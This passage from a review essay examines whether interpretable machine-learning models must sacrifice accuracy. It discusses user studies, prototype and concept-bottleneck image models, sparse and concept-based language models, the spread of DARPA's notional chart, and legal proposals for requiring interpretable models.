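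Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with an online shop and three of its professional fraud analysts. The analysts reviewed real past transactions that a random forest had marked as doubtful, and they could approve each one, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 transactions under each of seven conditions. Two of the conditions used deliberately meaningless explanations, one listing inputs picked at random and the other listing irrelevant inputs, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

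The researchers measured how much revenue the shop would lose through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction only | 9.5% | 79 |
| Transaction and risk score | 8.9% | 51 |
| With TreeSHAP explanation | 9.7% | 67 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 10.0% | 66 |
| With LIME explanation | 11.6% | 58 |
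| With random explanation | 9.0% | 56 |
| With irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 62 |

The real explanations were no more useful than the nonsense ones, and analysts took longer with them than with the risk score alone. An earlier study with the same three analysts had found that explanations helped. But half the transactions in its sample were fraudulent, when the true share was about 15%, and it counted mistakes over small and large purchases equally.

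Three analysts are too few for a firm conclusion, and they saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or boredom may have affected the results. The experiment also had no interpretable model for comparison. Still, it casts some doubt on DARPA's hope that adding an explanation to a black box makes it more useful, and it suggests that Herm's high ratings for maps and examples might not lead to better diagnoses.

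### An account that is true to the model

Critics of black boxes have a reply that doesn't depend on the results of the user studies. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) argues that an approximate, post-hoc explanation may leave a user's concerns unanswered, whereas people can examine an interpretable model directly. If the loan officer misreads the three-question tree, a colleague can point to the right branch.

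The reply is correct about what the explanation contains, but people can still misread it. About three quarters of the people who saw Bell's house-price tree named the wrong input. Training or a better diagram might fix that kind of mistake, but more training wouldn't fix a false explanation.

Recent studies have tried to improve how additive models look to users. The 2025 study tests whether seeing a GAM's curves makes people more willing to rely on its predictions, but people can be willing to rely on a model without understanding it. In the apartment experiments, people who relied more on the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment ended up further from a sensible price.

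*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested understanding with only 25 participants, who ranged from novices to experts. They used plots in which the effect of one input can depend on another. After standard instructions, they each answered five warm-up questions about an artificial model, and 104 of the 125 answers (83.2%) were correct. They also found the new model easier to use than the alternative and felt more confident with it. These results are encouraging, but about one in six answers was wrong even in the warm-up. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* raises the question of which of several equally accurate GAMs best suits a particular user.

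The best evidence for the critics may be how Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found apartments that the model would misprice. They read its formula and saw that it placed too much value on extra bathrooms, which they point out would have been harder with a black box. Transparency helped the researchers catch the mistake because they had time to study the whole model, but it did not help the participants, who had to price one apartment after another. A lender might therefore have an analyst study the scoring system before anyone uses it, and ask loan officers to write down their own judgement of each applicant before they see the score.

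## Does the trade-off hold for images and language models?

The trade-off mostly holds for photographs and text, although it is small on some image tasks. Image classifiers built to be interpretable usually come within a few percentage points of ordinary networks, and on one medical task they did slightly better. Interpretable language models are further behind, or need far more computing power to keep up. In both fields, people can follow only part of what even the interpretable models do.

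### Why short rules fail on pixels

Unlike the lender's columns, the pixels in the insurer's roof photographs mean nothing on their own. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. A rule list could use them ("if the red value of pixel 31,007 is above 140, predict damage"), but if the photographer had stood one step to the left, that pixel might show a chimney instead of a tile. A missing tile can appear anywhere in the picture, at any size and in any light, so no single pixel can indicate whether a tile is missing.

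Single words carry more meaning than single pixels, and a filter that counts words can catch a lot of spam. But counting words can't distinguish "the roof leaked, not the gutter" from "the gutter leaked, not the roof". A language model also has to predict the next word after almost any text, which is much harder than sorting emails into two piles.

A program first has to turn the raw input into useful features. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write that early image models based on human-named features were less accurate than networks that learned everything from pixels, which created "a perceived tradeoff" between accuracy and interpretability. Since then, most researchers trying to build interpretable image models have kept the deep network and tried to make its last steps readable.

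### Birds that look like other birds

Rudin helped develop one of these attempts, ProtoPNet, a network that classifies a photograph by comparing parts of it with parts of photographs from its training data. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the network and reported tests on a public collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

An ordinary image network first reduces the photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 patches, each described by at least 128 numbers. ProtoPNet also stores ten prototypes for each species, which are descriptions of the same kind. It measures the distance d between each prototype and every patch, and turns the smallest distance into a similarity score:

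similarity = log((d² + 1) ÷ (d² + ε)).

Here ε (epsilon) is a tiny number that keeps the similarity score finite. If ε is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a distance of 1 scores 0.7. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one example, a bird's head had a similarity of 6.5 to the head of a red-bellied woodpecker, its wing had a similarity of 4.4 to that species' wing, and the network classified the bird as a red-bellied woodpecker.

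During training, the program first adjusts the network so that patches end up close to prototypes of their own species and far from those of other species. It then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of that species, so that people can look at it. Finally, it readjusts the weights in the sum.

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the ordinary one, using photographs cropped to the bird:

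| Underlying network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes improved accuracy on the two weakest networks and reduced it on the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best ProtoPNet was 2.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary network. The choice of underlying network made a larger difference, since the ordinary versions ranged from 74.6% to 82.3%.

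Chen and colleagues added up the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8% accuracy, about level with some of the best networks of the time. But three ordinary networks might also have done better together than alone, and the combined model has up to 6,000 prototypes. On uncropped photographs, the combined model reached 80.8%, while the best competing model they tested it against reached 86.5%. They acknowledge "some accuracy gap" and suggest that more training effort might reduce it.

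### Naming the parts first

Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as "bone spur" or "black wing", and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can correct that prediction and see how the answer changes.

The model has two stages, and there are several ways to train them. In the independent version, the second stage learns from the true concepts. In the sequential version, it learns from the first stage's predictions. In the joint version, both stages learn at once, by minimising

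error on the answer + λ × error on the concepts.

With a small λ, training can bend the concepts to get better answers.

Koh and colleagues tested all three on 36,369 knee X-rays and the same bird species that Chen's team used. The X-ray models predicted ten clinical concepts and then graded arthritis from 0 to 3. The bird models predicted 112 attributes and then the species. Koh's team also trained an ordinary network, and another that learned to predict the concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its answer on them.

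| Model | Knees: typical error in grade | Birds: share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network on the knee images, and the sequential one needed only about a quarter of the data to match it. The task suits bottleneck models because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade, so they contain almost all the information that determines the right answer. The model in the last row is a fairer comparison than the ordinary network because it also learned from the concept labels. The bottleneck's lead over that model on the knee images is within the margin of error, and the joint model trails it by 3.7 points on the bird images,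 compared with 2.4 against the ordinary network.

The joint bottleneck did much better than the ordinary network when the researchers pasted each species onto one type of scene for training and a different type for testing. It got 48.2% of the test birds wrong, compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network, since wing colour is a better guide than scenery once the scenery has changed. The test was artificial, but the result fits DARPA's later remark that explainability can improve performance.

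### Do the parts mean what they seem to?

A person can read ProtoPNet's final sum, but the distances in it come from an ordinary deep network. Suppose the insurer's version matches a patch of roof with a training photograph of broken tiles. The match might depend on the cracks, the colour of the tiles or the shadow across them, and the insurer can't tell which by looking at the two images.

*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a second method that explains what each prototype captures. That may help, but it adds a post-hoc explanation to a model that was supposed to make such explanations unnecessary. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, instead show several patches for each prototype. The reader still has to guess what the patches have in common. If they are all the same shade of blue but have different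 shapes, for example, the prototype is probably about colour. Ma and colleagues, who include Rudin, report accuracy comparable to earlier prototype networks.

Concept bottlenecks have a related problem called leakage. The model outputs a number for "black wing" rather than a yes or no, and that number can carry information about the species that has nothing to do with wings. An analyst would read both 0.71 and 0.78 as "probably black", but the second stage might use the difference to tell two species apart.

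One way to test for leakage is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. In *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024), rounding substantially reduced the accuracy of a standard concept bottleneck on the bird data. Leakage is a likely reason, though rounding also discards real uncertainty, such as a 0.55 for a wing half in shadow. Hybrid models, which can also use information that bypasses the concepts, lost little accuracy, but their concepts don't fully account for their answers even without rounding.

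Koh and colleagues had themselves found that when they gave the concepts very little weight in training on the knee X-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its grades slightly worse. The model had evidently learned to use its concept values for something other than what their labels described.

The bird labels may encourage this. To clean up noisy annotations, the researchers gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a crow is labelled black-winged even in photos that don't show its wings. For those photos, a model has to predict the wing colour from something else, perhaps by recognising the crow first, in which case the explanation "it has black wings, so it is a crow" would reverse the model's actual reasoning.

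*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) cites at least four papers with "leakage" in their titles. Some concept bottleneck models may come close to ordinary networks in accuracy because leakage makes them less interpretable than they look.

### A transformer with most of its wiring removed

The closest thing to a measured version of DARPA's chart comes from research on language models. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (November 2025), plots the capability of small language models against a measure of their interpretability.

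In an ordinary transformer, each unit is connected to almost every unit in the neighbouring layers, and a unit may be involved in many unrelated tasks. Gao and colleagues trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

They measure capability by the model's loss when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary code. A lower loss means better predictions.

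To measure interpretability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model that could still reach a loss of 0.15 with every other unit frozen at its average value. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The researchers counted the connections in this part, which they call a circuit, and took the geometric mean over the tasks, which limits the effect of one huge circuit. For circuits of 10 and 1,000 connections, the geometric mean is 100, whereas the ordinary average is 505.

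Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model of the same capability. Removing more weights from a model of a given size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse, so there was a trade-off. But a larger model with the same number of remaining weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions. The trade-off curve therefore moved as the models grew, which DARPA's fixed chart can't show.

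The smallest circuits are simple enough to describe in full. The one for quotation marks has nine connections. An early layer detects the opening quotation mark and records its type, and a later layer copies that record to the end of the string.

Another circuit keeps track of nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers realised that a long list would dilute the average, and they found that the model closed long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistake. The researchers could predict this error from their explanation, which is better evidence of understanding than a high rating from a user.

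Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same capability. With equal computation, the gap in capability would be much larger than the plot of loss against circuit size suggests. Crook and colleagues wanted to add time to DARPA's chart as a third dimension, and a chart for language models would also need an axis for computing power.

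Gao and colleagues also admit that circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability. They chose three circuits because they looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day each. On harder tasks, concepts were often still spread across several units.

Later work gives some support to the interpretability measure. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested one of these models and found that many of its remaining weights could be explained one at a time, which was not true of ordinary models. This finding doesn't lessen the models' drawbacks.

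### Steerling and the claim of no loss

OpenAI's approach is one of several, which the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) groups under five design principles, including sparsity and the alignment of a model's internal features with human concepts. The most ambitious example of such alignment comes from the company Guide Labs. In December 2025, its researchers Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo claimed in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* to have built a model of that size "without sacrificing performance". Guide Labs made a more modest claim when it released the model in February 2026, putting its performance "within range" of models trained on two to seven times more data (*Steerling-8B*, 2026).

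The full technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, followed in August. Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck for text. Just before it chooses a word, it splits its internal signal into three parts, so that

score of a word = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder.

A separate program had labelled the training text with about 34,000 named concepts. The model learned about 101,000 other concepts by itself, and these have no names. The remainder is whatever neither group of concepts captures.

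Steerling's base model averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, and six other models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. It beat LLaMA 2 and an early DeepSeek model and trailed the other four by 8 to 16 percentage points. Madsen and colleagues call this competitive because the others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. After further training to follow instructions, Steerling averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests. Five competitors averaged 45.4% on those tests, and only LLaMA 2 scored lower than Steerling.

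These figures don't support a claim of no loss in performance, but they don't prove that interpretability caused the gap either, since Steerling also had less training. The comparison is rough because Guide Labs took most of the competitors' scores from published reports instead of testing the models itself.

A better test is to train the same model with and without the concept layer, which Madsen and colleagues did at smaller sizes. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. The trend is encouraging, but part of it arises because the concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model and only 4% of Steerling, which puts small interpretable models at a disadvantage that shrinks as they grow. Steerling also used about 250 times as much computing as the largest of these paired tests, and it has no counterpart without the concept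 layer.

The model itself provides more direct evidence of a trade-off. Madsen and colleagues could have forced every prediction through the concepts by removing the remainder, but they kept it because removing it reduced the model's capability too much.

The concept layer accounts for about 88% of the total size of the contributions to each prediction, but this includes the unnamed concepts. A single prediction can draw on up to 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. A reader can see that a named concept raised the score of a word, but not how the 8-billion-parameter network detected the concept.

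A forum post about *Steerling-8B* raises the same worry as leakage does for birds, that training could label the model's signals without the labels having any real effect on its output. The named concepts feed into the score, and the researchers could make the model write about a chosen concept by boosting it, which raised the concept's presence from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2. But at that stage roughly a third of the concepts they tried never switched on, however much they were boosted, and the researchers had to train the model specifically to respond to boosting.

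All of these results come from the developer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a January 2026 survey by other researchers, states that language models designed to be interpretable "typically underperform" black boxes on large, complex tasks. It cites work from 2024 for this claim, so the claim is not an assessment of Steerling. An independent team could settle much of the question by training an 8-billion-parameter model with and without the concept layer, using the same data, and running the same tests on both versions.

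### Measured curves beside a drawn one

Researchers have now measured several curves like the ones DARPA only sketched. In *Concepts from Representations* (2026), for example, an image model's accuracy rises with the number of concepts it may use and has nearly levelled off by 300 concepts.

| Source | Performance | Interpretability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Error on the answer | Error on the concepts | Little trade-off on knees, some on birds |
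| *Concepts from Representations* | Accuracy on three image datasets | Number of concepts | More concepts help, up to about 300 |
| Gao and colleagues | Next-token loss | Connections per circuit | A trade-off at each model size, milder in larger models |
| Madsen and colleagues | Next-token or masked-token loss | Four measures, such as the concepts' share of each prediction | Both improve with more computing power |

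Unlike DARPA's chart, these curves come from trained models, and their axes have units. A reader can see how much performance a model loses on a particular task for a given amount of interpretability, and can repeat the experiment to check the result.

Each curve covers only one method. Nobody can convert connections per circuit into errors on bird attributes, so the four results can't go on one plot, and none of them shows where a decision tree or a random forest would fall. They are also open to Rudin's objection to trade-offs made by cutting down one model. That objection is strong for the lender, who can try scoring systems and GAMs, but weaker for images and text, where the known alternatives also depend on a deep network.

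The people who build interpretable models concede much of this, as Rudin did with her exception for images, speech and some language tasks. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models like theirs are "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities", and hope to use them to study ordinary models. They also raise the possibility that more capable language models do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". Choosing between two quotation marks is too easy a task to test this. If it is true, no amount of computing power would produce a small circuit for those complex tasks, and the trade-off there would be permanent.

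## How did the chart shape research on explainable AI?

The DARPA chart spread widely, often without the word "notional". It is much harder to show that the chart changed what researchers worked on. Most of DARPA's teams tried to explain deep networks or other black boxes, but they had reasons to do so besides believing in the trade-off.

### Copies without the label

A much-cited 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues includes an influential copy of the chart, redrawn to mark the area where explanation methods might improve the trade-off. They call the figure "tentative" in the text and credit earlier work, including Gunning's, but the caption has neither the warning nor the credit. The figure is not based on data.

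The text also limits the trade-off to complex problems with plenty of varied data, a condition missing from the figure. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues contrast these problems with tightly controlled industrial processes, where the inputs rise and fall together and the data cover few of the possible values, so a complex model has little extra to learn. But elsewhere in the survey they write that "there is a trade-off" without these conditions, so people can cite them for either a general trade-off or a limited one.

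Later surveys repeated the claim in different forms. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security* (2022) uses DARPA's sentence almost word for word, including "often": the algorithms that often perform best, such as deep learning, are the least explainable. The survey then mentions a method that made models smaller and easier to interpret without reducing their performance. It also says too few people have studied the trade-off in cyber security, so its general claim about the trade-off came from outside the field.

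*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI): From Inherent Explainability to Large Language Models*, by Mumuni and Mumuni (January 2025), includes a new figure that ranks families of models by accuracy and interpretability. They call the trade-off "a widely studied phenomenon" and cite three works, but the figure is not based on data and has no "notional" label. They usefully warn in the caption that the low accuracy of rules and linear models assumes a complex problem, and that these models do well on simpler ones.

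Critics have spread the chart too. Rudin and Dziugaite both reprinted it, and Sina Fazelpour of Northeastern University redrew it in *Disciplining Deliberation* as a "widely shared illustration". His version comes from a 2019 publication by Gunning and others, which adapted it from a DARPA presentation. Repeated copying of this kind can easily lose a label in a slide's heading.

| Work | Form | Warning to the reader | Data |
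|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, 2019 | Redrawn chart | "Tentative", in the text only | None |
| *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Applications in Cyber Security*, 2022 | Words only | "Often" | None |
| *Disciplining Deliberation*, 2024 | Redrawn chart | The text disputes the usual reading | None |
| Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025 | New chart of model families | The caption assumes complex problems | None |

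The idea of a trade-off has also reached policy documents. In 2023 CERRE, a European think tank whose members include regulators and companies, published *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, which states that explainability "will always generate a cost". Part of that cost is staff time and computing, and Rudin agrees that good interpretable models take effort to build. The claim is more doubtful if the cost is meant to include accuracy. The US standards agency NIST is more cautious. According to Fazelpour, its plans for guidance on AI risk refer to trade-offs that "may exist" between the qualities of a trustworthy system.

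### What DARPA's eleven teams worked on

The chart is most likely to have influenced research in DARPA's own programme. Gunning and Aha describe the eleven teams that DARPA paid to develop explainable systems. They don't sort the teams by DARPA's three strategies (deep explanation, interpretable models and model induction), so the grouping below depends partly on judgement.

| Main approach | Teams | Number |
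|---|---|---|
| Deep explanation | UC Berkeley, Oregon State, SRI International, Raytheon BBN | 4 |
| Model induction | Charles River Analytics, Texas A&M, Rutgers | 3 |
| Interpretable models | UCLA, University of Texas at Dallas | 2 |
| A mixture | PARC, Carnegie Mellon | 2 |

Raytheon BBN's work is typical of the first group. The team matched units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could give these as its reasons for recognising a bicycle. For model induction, Texas A&M used deep networks to make predictions and trained simpler models to imitate the networks and explain their predictions. The Dallas team built models that combine logic with probability, a family that includes decision trees, and used them to recognise activities in cooking videos.

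Some of these placements are debatable. Oregon State trained a second network to explain the first, which is close to model induction, and UCLA's interpretable graphs used features from deep networks. Carnegie Mellon worked both on policies that are explainable from the start and on explanations of existing black boxes. But even counting both mixed teams, only four of the eleven worked on interpretable models. At least ten used neural networks somewhere in their work.

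DARPA funded interpretable models, but as a minority of its programme. The programme's focus on images, video and simulated vehicles is enough to explain this without the chart. None of the problems Gunning and Aha list clearly involves an ordinary table of records like the lender's. Their summary table of the teams' approaches also doesn't mention rule lists, scoring systems or GAMs, although DARPA's call for proposals had named the Bayesian rule list as an example. The programme therefore did little to test whether such models could match black boxes on tabular data.

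DARPA's evaluation plan also used black boxes as the baseline. Each team had to test whether its explainable system performed better or worse than the best "nonexplainable" ones. This was a sensible way to measure how much performance a system lost by being explainable. But the plan didn't include a test of whether a black box performed better than the best interpretable model, which is the comparison a lender needs before buying a random forest.

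### Did belief in the trade-off put researchers off?

Rudin claims that belief in the trade-off "has led many researchers to forgo the attempt" to build an interpretable model. She doesn't say how many researchers, and she blames the belief rather than the chart, which she treats as an example of that belief. To her knowledge, every recent review of the subject had implied that the trade-off generally occurs.

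Other researchers agree that post-hoc explanation gets more attention. Mumuni and Mumuni write that most methods in explainable AI are post-hoc. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers have concentrated on explaining black boxes instead of developing interpretable models. Both claims are informed impressions, and neither is supported by a count.

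In December 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues counted publications on explainable AI by searching Scopus, a database of research papers, for related terms in titles, abstracts and keywords. They found that interest in techniques for explaining AI models had spread through the research community only from 2017, the year DARPA's programme began.

The timing fits other explanations as well as it fits the idea that DARPA made the subject popular. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues had published LIME, a popular post-hoc method, and the European Union had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many people expected to require explanations of automated decisions.

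A keyword search is also a poor way to compare research on interpretable models with research on post-hoc explanation. Rudin points out that many papers on interpretable models don't have "interpretable" or "explainable" in their titles. A statistician who publishes a scoring system for heart disease may call it a risk score. A count based on those terms would miss that paper and include one that applies LIME to a neural network, so it would exaggerate any shift towards post-hoc explanation.

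Rudin herself gives several other reasons why researchers neglect interpretable models. Universities now train them in deep learning but not in interpretable machine learning, and the standard software toolkits offer little help with it. An analyst at the lender might therefore choose a random forest without any view on the trade-off, because she can train one in minutes and has never learned to build a good scoring system.

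Companies also have a financial reason to prefer secret models. They can charge for every prediction a secret model makes, but customers could copy a scoring system that fits on an index card. Rudin considers this a major obstacle that only policy can remove, and it would remain even if everybody stopped believing in the trade-off.

The belief in a trade-off between accuracy and explainability is also older than the chart. Breiman graded decision trees and random forests on both in 2001, and Fazelpour traces discussion of the trade-off among statisticians to at least 1999. Deep learning was already spreading quickly when the chart appeared, and according to CERRE's report it had received most of the media attention given to AI since 2012. Researchers who wanted to explain the systems companies were using had to study black boxes, whether or not they thought black boxes were more accurate.

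Work on interpretable models continued after 2016. Researchers introduced CORELS in 2017, ProtoPNet in 2018 and the explainable boosting machine in 2019. There might have been more such work without the chart, but these examples make it hard to argue that the chart stopped this research.

The chart probably strengthened a belief that was already common, and DARPA's authority made the belief easier to cite. Researchers could measure its effect by checking how many papers that use black boxes on tabular data test a good interpretable model first. If papers that cite the chart run that test less often than similar papers that don't, Rudin's claim would have some support. The comparison wouldn't prove that the chart was the cause, since researchers who had already given up on interpretable models might be more likely to cite it.

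### Rudin's two proposals for the law

Rudin proposes making organisations look for an interpretable model before they use a black box. Her stronger proposal is to ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She suggests that selling a black box in such a case could count as false advertising.

She expects companies to lose income under such a rule, and suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. This might work for a score that many courts could share. She admits that an overly broad ban could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help people.

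The ban would be hard to enforce because it would apply even if the model that triggers it exists but no one has found it. Suppose a lender uses a forest with an AUC of 0.84, and its best scoring system reaches 0.82. The lender can prove that this scoring system is worse, but not that every possible scoring system, rule list and GAM is. If a researcher published a better GAM a year later, a regulator would have to decide whether the lender had been breaking the law all along. The regulator would also have to decide which measure to use and how small a difference counts as "the same".

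The weaker proposal avoids most of these difficulties. It would create a duty to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem, so customers and regulators could judge whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of transparency.

The lender could still choose a weak model to report. If it reported only its small decision tree, it would appear to need the forest, even if a scoring system performed as well as the forest. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to make organisations try harder. That would work for a public dataset, which critics can analyse, but outsiders can't check a bank's private records. A regulator could reduce the problem by requiring several methods, such as a scoring system and a GAM with pairs as well as a tree.

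Some existing guidance is close to what Rudin wants. In their survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues pass on guidelines that developers should consider standard interpretable models first, and choose a black box only when its superior modelling abilities suit the problem. The guidelines are advisory, and Rudin may not have been their source. They appear a few pages after a version of the chart she dislikes.

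European law has mostly required explanations. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Rudin objects that a company can meet such a requirement with a post-hoc explanation, and that it is unclear whether the explanation must be complete or even accurate.

A case about credit scores shows how demanding the requirement might become. In March 2023, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice argued in a dispute involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that people should receive a sufficiently detailed explanation of how the agency calculates a score and why it reached a particular result. A lender that uses a scorecard could meet this requirement by handing it over, but one that uses a random forest would have to rely on a post-hoc method, which the court might not accept.

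The Court of Justice has gone further in cases about algorithms that screen people for terrorist risks. The court requires that reviewers be able to understand the reasons for each alert, so that they can catch false alarms and discrimination. According to CERRE's report, the court has ruled out opaque machine learning for some uses that seriously affect people's rights, because nobody could give those reasons.

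The court's objection is stricter than Rudin's ban in one respect. She would allow a black box if no interpretable model performed as well, whereas the court's objection applies however well the alternatives perform. A government may therefore have to use a less accurate model, which is a concern raised in CERRE's report. If Rudin is right about tabular data, the loss of accuracy will often be small.

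### Choosing a point on a curve

Fazelpour's objection is different and would apply even to a curve drawn from excellent data. He argues that such curves encourage people to divide the work badly. Engineers produce a Pareto frontier, a set of models in which any gain in one quality means a loss in the other, and philosophers and officials then debate which model to choose. He cites people who argue that doctors should put accuracy first and others who say fairness can justify giving up some accuracy, but both groups take the available options as fixed.

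DARPA didn't treat the trade-offs on its chart as fixed, since its programme aimed to find better ones. But some works that repeat its claim do frame the problem as a fixed trade-off. Mumuni and Mumuni describe efforts to balance "these competing goals", and the cyber security survey says it is essential for experts to maintain the trade-off between performance and explainability.

Fazelpour first argues that the axes may not measure what people care about. Hardly anyone wants interpretability for its own sake. For example, a loan applicant wants to know how to get a loan, and a loan officer wants to know when to overrule the model. A short decision tree might serve neither of them, so a lender that chose one could give up accuracy and gain nothing. Fazelpour also cites a study in which people trusted predictions less after learning that they came from a simple tree.

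His second point is that the most accurate model may not lead to the most accurate decisions when a person uses it. His example has two equally common types of case, such as two types of patient. The numbers are average losses, so lower is better.

| Who decides | First type | Second type | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Doctor | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
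| Doctor with model A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Doctor with model B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In the last two rows, each case goes to either the doctor or the model, whichever handles that type better. Model A is more accurate than model B, but the doctor should work with B because it is strong where the doctor is weak. A hospital that used a chart ranking models by their accuracy when working alone would choose A.

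The example assumes that somebody knows which cases to give to the doctor. An interpretable model might help with this. For instance, a loan officer who can see that the scoring system ignores savings could take over the applications where savings matter. But in the experiments on apartment prices, people who could see the model's formula were sometimes worse at correcting its mistakes. Fazelpour has shown that a less accurate model can lead to better decisions, but not that an interpretable one usually will.

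His third point concerns what happens after a model goes into use. Suppose the lender retrains its forest, and the new version is more accurate overall but worse for self-employed applicants. Loan officers who had learned to trust the old forest on those applicants would make more mistakes, at least for a while. The lender might do better with a less accurate update that behaves more like the old version. Similarly, in Rudin's work on New York's electrical grid, models that people could read helped them improve the data over time.

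Fazelpour accepts that an interpretable model can reduce accuracy and that involving more people in a decision can cause delays. But before the lender debates how much accuracy to give up, it should check whether better data, a different division of work or another kind of model would remove the need to choose.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often present the trade-off as an open question. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* called it "much disputed" in 2021. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes it as "widely debated" and cites work on both sides, including objections from theory and from practice. It explores the trade-off with an algorithm that tries both to classify texts well and to give explanations that match the reasons people give.

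Garouani and colleagues set out both positions in March 2025, writing that sceptics consider the trade-off uncommon in practice. In their abstract, they promise to clarify "the chasm between explaining black boxes" and adopting interpretable models, wording very close to a sentence in Rudin's abstract. Her criticism has clearly influenced how some researchers describe the problem, but it hasn't persuaded everyone. Mumuni and Mumuni presented the trade-off as a general tendency in January 2025.

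Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, call the trade-off "contentious". They summarise the sceptics as saying that it makes sense in theory but that people seldom observe it, largely because nobody has an objective measure of interpretability. This is a weak reason to doubt the trade-off, because without such a measure nobody can show that models can be made more interpretable without losing performance either. The comparisons on tabular data are better evidence for the sceptics, because they measure the accuracy of particular interpretable models without scoring interpretability.

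Rossberg and colleagues also tested a trade-off that the DARPA chart leaves out, between accuracy and how well people understand the inputs. An applicant who doesn't know what "revolving credit utilisation" means can't follow even a three-question tree that uses it. The researchers asked volunteers to rate how well they understood the columns of two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and the other about signs that a patient smokes. For each dataset, they took the ten most useful columns and kept the five that people understood best. They then compared models that used those five with models that used the five most useful columns.

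The researchers report that the models with easier-to-understand columns still classified cases well. They judged the new explanations more understandable from their own reading and haven't yet tested them on users. The volunteers also weren't necessarily the people who would receive the explanations, which matters because a doctor may find a blood test easier to understand than a phone customer would. The lender could do the same cheaply by asking a few applicants which of its columns they understand, then checking how much accuracy its scoring system loses without the others.
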